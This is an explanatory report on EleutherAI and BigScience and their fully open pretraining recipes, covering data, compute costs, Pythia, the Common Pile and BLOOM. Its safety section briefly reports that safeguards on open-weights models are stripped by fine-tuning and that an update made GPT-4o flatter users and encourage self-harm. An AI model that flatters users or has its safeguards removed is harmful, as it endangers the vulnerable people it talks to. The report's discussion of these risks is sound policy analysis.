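# Nonprofit and academic organizations that release fully open pretraining recipes

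## What a fully open recipe contains and what it costs

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training it to predict text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable models and keep the parameters, training text and code private. Meta and several Chinese developers let anyone download the parameters of some models but publish far less about how they trained them. A few nonprofits, universities and public research programmes train models from scratch and publish nearly everything: the text, the code, the settings, and copies of the model saved partway through training.

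Six of these projects have done the most to establish the practice. EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers, and BigScience was a temporary collaboration that trained one very large model on a public supercomputer. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a nonprofit in Seattle, and a university in Abu Dhabi backs LLM360. The Swiss AI Initiative is a public research programme, and Marin is a Stanford project whose developers work in public. They publish recipes, meaning everything another group would need to repeat a training run.

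### How pretraining works

Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of training. The developer gathers text, mostly from copies of the public web, and runs code to filter out duplicates, spam and other unwanted text. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries.

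The model's parameters start random. The software feeds the model a stretch of text, and at each position the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. The software works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it.

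Each such update is called a step. It usually averages over a batch of several million tokens, so a run on one trillion tokens with batches of four million takes 250,000 steps. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers.

The learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model's weights, normally shrinks towards the end of the run. Many developers save their best text for that period and train on it in a shorter stage called midtraining. The result is a base model, which continues a passage of text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model.

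### The parts of a recipe

Each step leaves something behind that a developer can publish or keep.

| Part of the recipe | What an outsider can find out with it |
|---|---|
| Raw data | Did the model read a particular document, or the answers to a benchmark? |
| Filtering code | What did the developer throw away, and what would a stricter filter have caught? |
| Data mix and order | How much of each source did the model read, and what had it read by a given step? |
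| Tokenizer | Which languages break into more pieces, and so cost more to process? |
| Settings (model size, learning rate, batch size) | Does a result come from the data or from a choice about the training procedure? |
| Training code | Did the developer do what the technical report describes, and what happens if one thing changes? |
| Intermediate checkpoints | At what point did an ability or a bias appear? |
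| Logs | When did the loss jump, and when did staff step in or restart the run? |
| Evaluation code and results | Do the published scores hold up when someone else runs the tests? |

The parts of a recipe are more useful together than separately. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can reproduce a passage because it was trained on that passage many times. The researcher can count the copies in the data, use the data order to find the training steps at which they appeared, and compare checkpoints saved just before and after those steps to see what each exposure changed. Without the order, the checkpoints still show when the model learned the passage, but the researcher cannot connect that to what the model was trained on at the time. With the data and training code, the researcher can also run a more direct test by removing the passage and training again.

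### Where the definitions draw the line

An open-weights release contains the final parameters without the data and code that produced them. Anyone who downloads the parameters can run the model, examine its internals and train it further, but can't answer most of the questions in the table. A fully open release adds the training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs. Ai2's 2025 *Olmo 3* announcement describes one that covers every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency.

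Two standards try to make such distinctions official. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, sort releases into three classes, each including everything in the one below:

- Class III, "Open Model", needs the architecture, the final parameters and documentation, including evaluation results and a summary of the data.
- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model.
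- Class I, "Open Science", adds the datasets, the code that processed them, a detailed research paper, and intermediate checkpoints with their log files.

A restrictive licence on even one required component also disqualifies a release from that class, so White and colleagues describe BigScience's BLOOM model as "source-available" rather than open. They exempt datasets, which may carry any licence or none.

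The other standard is the Open Source AI Definition, approved in October 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the established definition of open source software. It sets a single pass-or-fail threshold. For a system to pass, its developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and data processing, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Intermediate checkpoints appear only as an example of what a developer might include. The threshold falls between Class II and Class I because it requires the data-processing code but not necessarily the data.

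Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo, LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder, and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM would probably have passed under different legal terms. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed.

The fiercest objections to the definition are that it does not require developers to release every dataset. The Open Source Initiative defends this partly on legal grounds. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) points out that EU copyright law allows developers to train on copyrighted text but not to redistribute it. Patients may also agree to the use of their records in training but not to publication. If the definition required every dataset, the initiative argues, open source AI would shrink to a tiny niche while closed competitors trained on whatever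 they liked. It also denies that training data is equivalent to source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the data.

The initiative wants developers to share data where the law allows. In its FAQ, it says that data anyone may copy and reshare "must be shared". The definition itself is looser and requires only a list of the publicly available data and where to get it.

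Critics find the comparison with software unconvincing. *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a post on the initiative's own forum, points out that a program such as the text editor Emacs can be run and checked on a proprietary operating system, whereas a model's output depends on its training data in every respect. According to slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), the Free Software Foundation would call an application nonfree if it rested on private medical data, though using it might be ethically excusable, and Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy expected a reasonable answer to take at least a decade. The slides also record the opposite complaint, that the definition requires too much, since developers have built thousands of variants of Llama without its training code and none of the top commercial releases qualify. When FOSS Force (2025) went back to two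 early critics a year later, neither had changed their mind. One of them, Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open source definition, said that companies were still describing things as open source when they were not.

Both sides have a point, because they have different users in mind. People adapting a model to a new task can do a great deal with weights and code, but those tracing where a behaviour came from need the training text itself, since nobody can search a description for a leaked benchmark question or retrain a model on it. The initiative concedes that training data is important for *studying* a model. White and colleagues offer a partial way round the legal problem by letting developers link to raw datasets elsewhere and publish only the processing code, but this stops working if the links break.

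### The cost of one run

The arithmetic behind a training bill is simple enough to do by hand. The usual estimate of the operations in a run is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass adds about four more, because the software has to compute how the loss depends on each layer's inputs as well as on its parameters. The estimate leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text the model processes at once.

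A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the formula counts only these active parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, needs roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary 10-billion-parameter model, although the processors still have to hold all 100 billion in memory.

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on one trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 105 million seconds, or 29,000 GPU-hours. With 256 GPUs, the run would take just under five days.

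The price of a GPU-hour fluctuates a lot. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives that price for completed rentals of Nvidia's H100 chip in mid-October 2026, and a median advertised price of $3.53. The example run would cost about $80,000 at $2.74 an hour and a little over $100,000 at $3.53. A year earlier it might have cost less than $50,000, since SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025. Prices have since started falling again, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

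The assumed speed is also somewhat optimistic, at about 40% of the chip's theoretical peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining at two Chinese companies. A real run gives a better check. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that Ai2 spent 234,475 H100 hours pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 6 trillion tokens. By the formula, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 30% of peak. At Ai2's speed, the example takes 39,000 GPU-hours and costs about $107,000.

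### The cost of finding the recipe

These costs are for a training run whose settings are already known to be good. Developers find those settings by training many smaller models, comparing data mixes, and abandoning runs that go wrong. Ai2's statement *Open by design* (May 2026) estimates that this exploratory work takes 82% of a training effort in some cases. If the final run is the other 18%, the whole effort is about 5.6 times the size of the final run.

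Morrison and colleagues report that Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, took 8.34 million GPU-hours to develop and train. The final runs used 1.49 million of those hours, so development accounted for about 82% of the total. All the GPU-hours together would cost about $23 million at the October rental price, although Ai2 did not necessarily pay that rate. In an earlier count, for models whose development centred on pretraining, that share was only about half.

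Individual stages differ widely from the average. Exploration made up 68.5% of the hours for pretraining, so that stage took about 3.2 times the hours of its final runs. The share was 97.5% for midtraining and data mixing, where Ai2 used 2.4 million GPU-hours on experiments to settle final runs that took 62,000. It was nearly as high in most of the post-training stages. A group that wants only a base model can therefore count just pretraining, midtraining and data mixing, which gives a multiplier of about 4.9. That raises the $80,000 example to roughly $390,000, compared with $450,000 at the full 5.6. Neither figure includes salaries or synthetic training data, for which Ai2 used another 4.9 million hours on slower AMD processors.

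The pattern in Olmo 3 also appears elsewhere. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses training logs to show that final training of Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, took less than 4% of the computing, while debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of research computing spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. These company figures are weaker evidence because research budgets also pay for work unrelated to any released model.

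Ai2 uses the 82% to argue for openness. When a laboratory documents its experiments, others need not repeat them, and each GPU-hour serves more than one model. The argument holds for a group that copies a published recipe exactly, since it pays for little beyond the final run. But the Open Source AI Definition and the Model Openness Framework both focus on the model that a developer releases, and neither requires the results of discarded experiments. A developer could therefore meet the highest standard without publishing what did not work, and others would have to rediscover it.

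A project also saves less the more it departs from the recipe it copies. At Kyutai, the full cost was about 6.5 times that of the final training run for a fairly standard text model, and about 40 times for the main speech model, which had few precedents.

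## EleutherAI, from volunteer group to research institute

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in 2020 and kept its weights and training data private. That July, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a server on the chat platform Discord for people who wanted to build an equivalent and give it away. Anyone could join, and members held almost all their discussions in public. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) write in *EleutherAI* that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields.

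EleutherAI never built a model as large as GPT-3, but between March 2021 and February 2022 it released three generations of models, each including the largest English model of its type then open to the public. Other people paid for the processors it used.

### Training on donated processors

Leahy already had access to TPUs, Google's AI chips, because of an earlier attempt to reproduce GPT-2. The access came through the TPU Research Cloud, a Google programme that lets members use clusters of more than 1,000 chips for free, according to Analytics India Magazine.

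The volunteers also needed text, since OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 sources into 825 GiB of mostly English writing. Most large models of the time relied on crawls of the public web, but The Pile added research papers, court opinions, code and books to its web pages because earlier work suggested that models trained on varied text handle unfamiliar subjects better. Its creators also repeated the sources they thought best, so a source's share of the training text depends on its size multiplied by the number of passes.

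| Source | Raw size (GiB) | Passes | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (filtered web pages) | 227 | 1 | 18.1% |
| PubMed Central (biomedical papers) | 90 | 2 | 14.4% |
| Books3 (published books) | 101 | 1.5 | 12.1% |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 63 | 2 | 10.0% |
| ArXiv (mathematics, computing and physics papers) | 56 | 2 | 9.0% |
| GitHub (code) | 95 | 1 | 7.6% |
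| FreeLaw (US court opinions) | 51 | 1.5 | 6.1% |
| English Wikipedia | 6 | 3 | 1.5% |
| 14 other sources | 135 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 21.2% |

The group trained its first two generations of models on the TPUs. GPT-Neo came in versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The volunteers regarded these models as practice and left them on hard drives for months. They released them in March 2021 and were surprised by the public response. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed in June and performed about as well as the GPT-3 version of similar size.

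For anything larger they turned to CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs. Under the terms EleutherAI (2021) published, CoreWeave would supply enough GPUs to train a model on GPT-3's scale. In return, the volunteers would thank the company publicly, try to compress the model to make it cheaper to run, and publish the weights. No money changed hands. CoreWeave did have something to gain, and when the model was ready, it offered access through a hosting service it ran with another firm.

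A global chip shortage delayed the hardware for most of 2021, and the resulting model, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion parameters instead of 175 billion. Black, Biderman and colleagues trained it on 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs, as they report in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022). Comparing settings at full size was impractical, so they picked a learning rate between those that OpenAI had published for two GPT-3 models, and they acknowledge that their settings were almost certainly not the best. They also discovered, too late to restart, that a coding mistake had slightly changed the model's architecture, though small-scale tests suggested that the change did no harm.

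EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 400 to 470 billion tokens, depending on which of the group's accounts is right. By the usual formula, that is about 5 × 10²² FLOP. At the speed Black and colleagues report, training needed 114,000 to 135,000 GPU-hours, or seven to eight weeks on 96 GPUs. The model did better than a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta on 22 of 32 comparisons and worse on four.

The group saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and promised copies to anyone who asked. By the time EleutherAI wrote up the episode, it had received no serious requests.

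### From volunteers to paid staff

The group nearly collapsed in the months after that release. Leahy and Black left to run Conjecture, a company working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Gao and Ben Wang, who had led the work on GPT-J, went to OpenAI. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, hired most of the people who worked on images. Stella Biderman, one of the remaining leaders, concluded that EleutherAI could not keep people as unpaid volunteers after teaching them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Volunteers also tended to drift away from dull tasks, a problem Phang and colleagues describe too.

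Biderman spent the summer of 2022 planning a nonprofit research institute, and EleutherAI incorporated as one in early 2023. In its announcement, EleutherAI said that more than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full time. Biderman became executive director, and Leahy stayed on the board.

The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists the first backers as Stability AI, Hugging Face (which hosts open models), the GPU companies CoreWeave and Lambda, the design company Canva, and former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman. Four of the six sold AI models, computing or related services. Phang and colleagues thank several of the same donors for money and computing without separating the two, so it's hard to tell how much of the early support was cash.

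Foundations were harder to persuade. When Biderman asks them for money, they often reply, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). OpenAI also started as a nonprofit and later set up a profit-making arm to raise capital. Biderman had turned down a prominent venture capitalist's offer to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its charitable status. At the time, EleutherAI's annual budget was under $3 million, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were hiring its staff at three or four times the pay.

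In February 2025 EleutherAI's backers were Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz; Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay's founder; and again Hugging Face and Stability AI. The Mozilla Foundation and the venture capital firm Sutter Hill Ventures also supported a dataset project that appeared that June. EleutherAI does some work without funding, including a mentored summer research programme it first ran in 2025.

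EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. That looks like a decline from 2023, although the earlier figure counted contributors doing research full time and may have included people on other payrolls. It has also turned to the US government for computing. *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman's statement to a Senate forum, describes a grant shared with the Canadian institute Mila and the German nonprofit LAION to use the supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

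The institute also changed its purpose from giving researchers access to large models to studying how such models work. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was only in a three-way tie for sixth among the largest public models, so researchers no longer depended on EleutherAI for access to one.

### Pythia, a set of models built for studying training

Many public models existed by then, but they were poorly suited to experiments. Developers had usually published only the finished weights or trained their small and large models on different data. A researcher who found a difference between two models could not tell whether size or something else had caused it.

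With *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) set out to remove those other differences. They trained models in eight sizes: 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. They trained every model on about 300 billion tokens, in 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens each. Within each set of eight models, the training text and its order were the same.

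Each model has 154 checkpoints: one of the random starting weights, ten from steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps. The early checkpoints are closer together because a model changes fastest at the beginning. The developers also released a tool that reconstructs the exact contents of every training batch.

If a passage appears once in the data, at step 80,500, a researcher can compare the checkpoints from steps 80,000 and 81,000 in all eight model sizes, because every model was trained on the passage at the same step. With different batch sizes, step 80,500 would fall at a different point in the data for each model. The interval contains 1,000 batches, or about two billion tokens, so the comparison narrows down the cause of any change but can't attribute it to the passage alone.

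The researcher can get a firmer answer by restarting training from a checkpoint and changing the text that follows. Biderman and colleagues did this with four of the models, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of the data. On a test of gender stereotypes about occupations, all four became less likely to choose the stereotyped pronoun. The original models, trained on the same text with its pronouns unchanged, served as the control. Many later safety studies rely on the same checkpoints and data.

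The developers trained each model twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Comparing the two versions shows how repeated documents affect a model, for example whether it memorizes more. However, removing duplicates shrank the Pile to 207 billion tokens, so the deduplicated models reach the end of their data around step 99,000 and start again. After that, they train on repeated text while the other models continue with mostly new text, so a careful comparison has to stop before that step or account for the difference.

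The first version of the model suite, released in December 2022, used larger batches for some model sizes and a different learning-rate schedule for the two largest. The developers did not expect either difference to affect the results much, but they retrained the whole suite to make the training settings consistent. Training one set of eight models took 136,070 A100 hours, so training two sets twice took 544,280. Stability AI provided the computing, which even at a dollar an hour would have cost more than a sixth of EleutherAI's 2025 annual budget.

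The Pythia suite lacks repeated runs with different random starting weights. Biderman and colleagues considered 25 runs per model and estimated the cost at about $10 million. Because there is only one run for each model size and dataset, a small difference between two Pythia models could be due to chance.

### The Common Pile and the price of open licences

Pythia's usefulness depends on the Pile, which contained much text that its creators had no licence to share. Books3, for instance, came from a private file-sharing site. Such material later led to a takedown of the Pile under US copyright law (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025, *The Common Pile v0.1*). Anyone who publishes a full recipe runs this risk, while a company that keeps its data secret is harder to accuse. Biderman told the Senate forum that every month another organization said it would like to be more open but feared the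 legal consequences.

EleutherAI and collaborators at the University of Toronto, Hugging Face, Ai2 and elsewhere built the Common Pile to test whether they could train a good model without unlicensed text. It contains 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including patents, court decisions, research papers, old books, code and parliamentary debates. Every document is supposed to be either in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. This excludes Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations.

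Checking licences was harder than choosing which ones to accept. People often repost copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give, a practice called licence laundering. Kandpal and colleagues excluded whole sources, such as the research index OpenAlex and an existing collection of YouTube transcripts, when they could not be confident that the rights holder had chosen the licence. They also excluded text written by language models, because nobody has settled whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text can carry an open licence.

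For web pages, the researchers searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for Creative Commons notices. A notice may cover only one photograph on a page, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those that openly licensed all their content. For video, they chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish original, openly licensed speech and transcribed 470,000 hours of it. They acknowledge that some mislabelled text probably got through.

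They then tested how the restriction affected performance by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The Common Pile model beat those trained on three earlier openly licensed collections on every benchmark, and beat the model trained on the original Pile on all but two. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web text, scored highest on most benchmarks. The Common Pile model did best on tests of academic knowledge and clearly worse on tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the dataset has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport, which people rarely publish under open licences.

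The full-size models, called Comma, have 7 billion parameters. The version trained on one trillion tokens outperformed earlier models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks, and by a wide margin on code, but it too was weaker on common sense. A training run of that size would cost roughly $100,000 at October 2026 rental prices. A second version, trained on two trillion tokens, was competitive with Meta's Llama 2. The models used for comparison date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results show that licensed text could have produced a model that was good by the standards of that period.

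Quantity is the more serious limit. At the Pile's ratio of about 0.29 tokens per byte, the Common Pile holds roughly 2.2 trillion tokens before filtering, and much of that is repetitive material such as patents. Comma's one-trillion-token run repeated its better sources up to six times. For the two-trillion-token run, the developers went through the same mix twice, using some sources 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained on 36 trillion tokens and outperformed Comma on most tests. A developer who accepts only openly licensed text has the right to publish all of it but, for now, cannot use most of the text that current models learn from.

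### Whether open release helps or harms safety

Many EleutherAI members released models partly because they feared advanced AI. The group argued in *Why Release a Large Language Model* that researchers cannot study a model's internals without its weights, and that some behaviours worth studying appear only in large models. If dangerous AI turns out to be a bigger version of the current design, the group reasoned, researchers should study that design while it is still harmless. GPT-3 had not caused a catastrophe, so another model of its scale seemed safe enough. But the group would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

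Opponents thought that releasing a model with its code and data would help everyone who builds AI, including those with no interest in safety, and might lead to dangerous systems sooner. They also thought it would give criminals and propagandists a tool that no company could switch off. Nora Belrose, who joined EleutherAI to work on interpretability, strongly disagreed with these views, which she described as too common among people concerned with alignment.

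EleutherAI replied that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which revealed that a fairly simple method worked with enough money. Any well-funded organization could now copy it, and OpenAI itself expected a lead of at most six months. The group thought that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause nearly all the harm from misuse and that withholding a model would not stop them. Black and colleagues added that governments and companies able to train their own models were far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual. They conceded that release might speed up capabilities research but judged the benefits greater, citing papers on memorization and other problems that researchers had been able to write because earlier models were public.

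The percentages are guesses that EleutherAI did not support with measurements. Its answer on acceleration is fairly convincing for the weights of GPT-J or GPT-NeoX-20B, which trailed what the leading companies already had, but less convincing for the data. Biderman and colleagues list large models that used the Pile, including Meta's OPT and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and Nvidia. Those companies could have collected other text, but the Pile saved them some of the work, as a published recipe is meant to do. An organization that publishes weights, data and code has to answer both objections, because the weights mainly raise the risk of misuse and the data and code mainly help other developers.

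The volunteers did not all stay equally committed to openness. According to a joke in EleutherAI's history, Leahy wanted Conjecture to be a place where he could legally stop employees from sharing hazardous information. Phang and colleagues admit that a group working in public cannot vet every conversation for dangerous ideas and has to trust its members' judgement. Biderman, however, told the Senate forum that keeping models closed mostly hides their dangers. Users can easily get round companies' safety filters, and companies have suspended the accounts of researchers who tested the limits.

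Open models have since become much more capable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best of them are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models, some of which are approaching their developers' thresholds for serious risk. EleutherAI's original argument relied on models of GPT-3's scale being harmless. That argument still applies to Pythia and Comma, which are small, but it cannot justify releasing a model near the frontier.

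Casper and colleagues also describe what a developer loses by releasing a model's weights. Users can delete any filter that sits outside the model and train the model further to remove its refusals. The developer can't see who is using the model or take it back. When OpenAI found in 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, it restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model downloaded more than three million times a month.

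Their evidence on misuse weakens EleutherAI's claim that a few powerful actors do nearly all the damage. Modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and people have published thousands of language models altered to remove safeguards. Much of this harm comes from individuals who could not have trained a model themselves.

Yet Casper and colleagues do not call for an end to open release. They think that open models allow wider research and help to spread power, and they set out 16 technical problems whose solution would make release safer. Of the group, Kyle O'Brien worked on Pythia and Shayne Longpre worked on the Common Pile. One promising approach is to remove dangerous material before pretraining, so that the model never learns it and users cannot easily restore it. Several experiments, including EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*,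 suggest that this works for broad fields such as the biology relevant to weapons. It has not worked for general tendencies such as toxicity, and OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss proved ineffective.

Nobody yet knows why filtering succeeds in some cases and fails in others. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing the filtering used, which makes results hard to compare. They want openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. This gives EleutherAI a better argument for openness than its original one, since outsiders need the training text and code to retrain a model and test a filter properly. EleutherAI now lists safeguards for downloadable models among its main research areas, and it runs an accelerator for such work with the safety organization FAR.AI. Even good filters may be little help against hacking,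 because attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge.

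## BigScience, a temporary collaboration on a public supercomputer

BigScience was a research workshop that began in early 2021, trained a model about the size of GPT-3, and wound down in mid-2022. Unlike EleutherAI, it never became a permanent institute. When BigScience started, EleutherAI was the only non-corporate group outside China developing large language models, according to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022).

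### A workshop without a legal entity

The idea came out of conversations between Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and two people responsible for the French supercomputer Jean Zay: Stéphane Requena of GENCI, the public body that provides France's national supercomputers, and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, the centre that runs this one. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, recount that the three first discussed what AI researchers could do with the machine's nearly 2,700 GPUs. They soon settled on a language model of around 100 billion parameters. Companies were training such models in private, without oversight from other researchers or from the people most likely to be harmed, and the organizers wanted to avoid what they called a "train first, ask questions later" attitude.

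More than 1,200 people registered, and Akiki and colleagues identified 365 who contributed directly to the released work. Most participants were computer scientists, but linguists, lawyers and philosophers also took part. A few members, including Stella Biderman, came from EleutherAI. Participants divided the work among 30 groups, which tried to make decisions by consensus and mostly in writing so that people in distant time zones could take part.

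The organizers considered founding a legal entity but decided it would take too long. Staying informal let company employees join without asking their managers to approve membership of a consortium, though it put off some firms with cautious legal departments. Without a legal entity, BigScience also could not pay contributors or buy data licences.

Hugging Face assigned more than half a dozen full-time staff to the training run and paid for all the infrastructure apart from Jean Zay's computing, according to its *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. Engineers at Microsoft and Nvidia spent weeks helping with the training software, and volunteers did much of the work on data and evaluation. When consensus came too slowly for a deadline, Hugging Face often contributed its own resources, and Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have got as far without those resources.

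### What the grant was worth

In February 2021 BigScience applied for 5 million GPU-hours on Jean Zay. ActuIA, a French AI news site, describes the resulting grant as a quarter of the machine's capacity. That is about right for one year, since 2,700 GPUs running continuously provide 23.7 million GPU-hours.

The grant's value in money is less certain. ITPro Today's *Meet BLOOM* puts it at $3 million, which is 60 cents an hour if it covers all 5 million hours, or $2.78 an hour if it covers only the 1.08 million hours of the final run. Slator's *BLOOM AI Language Model* quotes an estimate from the model's documentation that the same training would have cost $2 million to $5 million in a commercial cloud. The $3 million therefore looks more like the price of the final run than of all BigScience's work on the machine, although the early experiments used older, cheaper processors.

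### How volunteers assembled ROOTS

BigScience's training corpus, ROOTS, combines 498 datasets into 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience wanted people who knew each language to make more of the decisions about what to include, whereas most developers at the time started with a web crawl and filtered it with software.

The organizers began with eight of the most widely spoken languages and recruited fluent speakers of each. They later widened Swahili to the whole Niger-Congo family, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three fluent speakers could add another language if they promised to choose its sources and guide its processing. At hackathons, volunteers catalogued 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. These sources did not provide enough text for such a large model, so BigScience used OSCAR, a dataset drawn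 from Common Crawl, for 38% of the corpus.

When filtering the data, the developers defined good text as writing "by humans for humans", whatever its subject or grammar, and tried to remove only spam, processing errors and the like. Fluent speakers set the filtering thresholds for each language. The developers then deleted near-duplicates and used pattern-matching to remove identifiers such as social security numbers from the OSCAR portion, which they thought carried the greatest privacy risk.

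The effort to include more languages did little to balance the quantities of text, as the sizes that Le Scao and colleagues list make clear:

| Language | Size (GB) | Share of ROOTS |
|---|---|---|
| English | 485 | 30.0% |
| Simplified Chinese | 261 | 16.2% |
| French | 208 | 12.9% |
| Spanish | 175 | 10.8% |
| 13 programming languages | 175 | 10.8% |
| Portuguese | 79 | 4.9% |
| Arabic | 75 | 4.6% |
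| 22 Niger-Congo languages | 0.4 | 0.03% |
| 18 other languages | 156 | 9.7% |

The count of 46 languages exaggerates what the finished model can do. Nearly half of them share 0.03% of the text. Chitumbuka, spoken in Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, less than a short novel. The model could translate Swahili into English better than a small dedicated translation system, scoring 37.4 against 30.4 (higher is better), but it scored only 1.3 when translating Swahili into Yoruba.

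BigScience also tried to give the owners of the text some say over its use. One working group designed an international network of institutions that would host data under agreements with its owners about permitted uses. The group ran out of time to set up the network because the corpus had to be ready when the processors became available. Instead, the project sought permission directly from some providers, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept each source separate until late in the processing so that it could respect different terms.

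### The BLOOM run

The engineers first spent months failing to train a model with 104 billion parameters, whose loss kept climbing when it should have fallen. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) attributes this mainly to dirty data and float16, a number format that cannot hold values above about 65,500, so even 256 times 256 is too large. The bfloat16 format takes up the same space and handles far larger numbers, but it is less precise. The V100 processors used in the early experiments did not support bfloat16, but the A100s added to Jean Zay in early 2022 did.

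The team switched to the bfloat16 number format, cleaned the data and kept an extra stabilizing step in the network, even though small-scale tests suggested that the step made the model slightly worse. Le Scao and colleagues later wondered whether bfloat16 alone might have been enough to keep training stable.

The main run lasted from 11 March to 5 July 2022 and produced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. It used 384 A100 GPUs, with another 32 in reserve, for a total of 1,082,990 GPU-hours, or nearly 118 days on all 384. BLOOM trained on 366 billion tokens, which by the usual formula took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about eight times as much as GPT-NeoX-20B. The average speed works out to 32% of the GPUs' theoretical peak, close to Ai2's figure for Olmo 3.

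BigScience published the loss curve during training, along with a diary of the engineers' problems. One or two GPUs failed each week. Spare machines took over automatically, and each failure lost at most three hours of progress because the software saved a checkpoint every three hours. A shortage of disk space and a bug that froze data loading caused longer stoppages of five to ten hours. The loss spiked only once and recovered within 200 steps. The public record of the failed 104-billion-parameter model is probably more useful to another group than the record of this smooth run, because it documents settings to avoid.

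BLOOM performed about as well as its closest equivalent, Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT. On English comprehension tests, it generally did worse than OPT when given no worked example, and as well or better when given one. It was better at summarizing text in other languages.

### How open the result was

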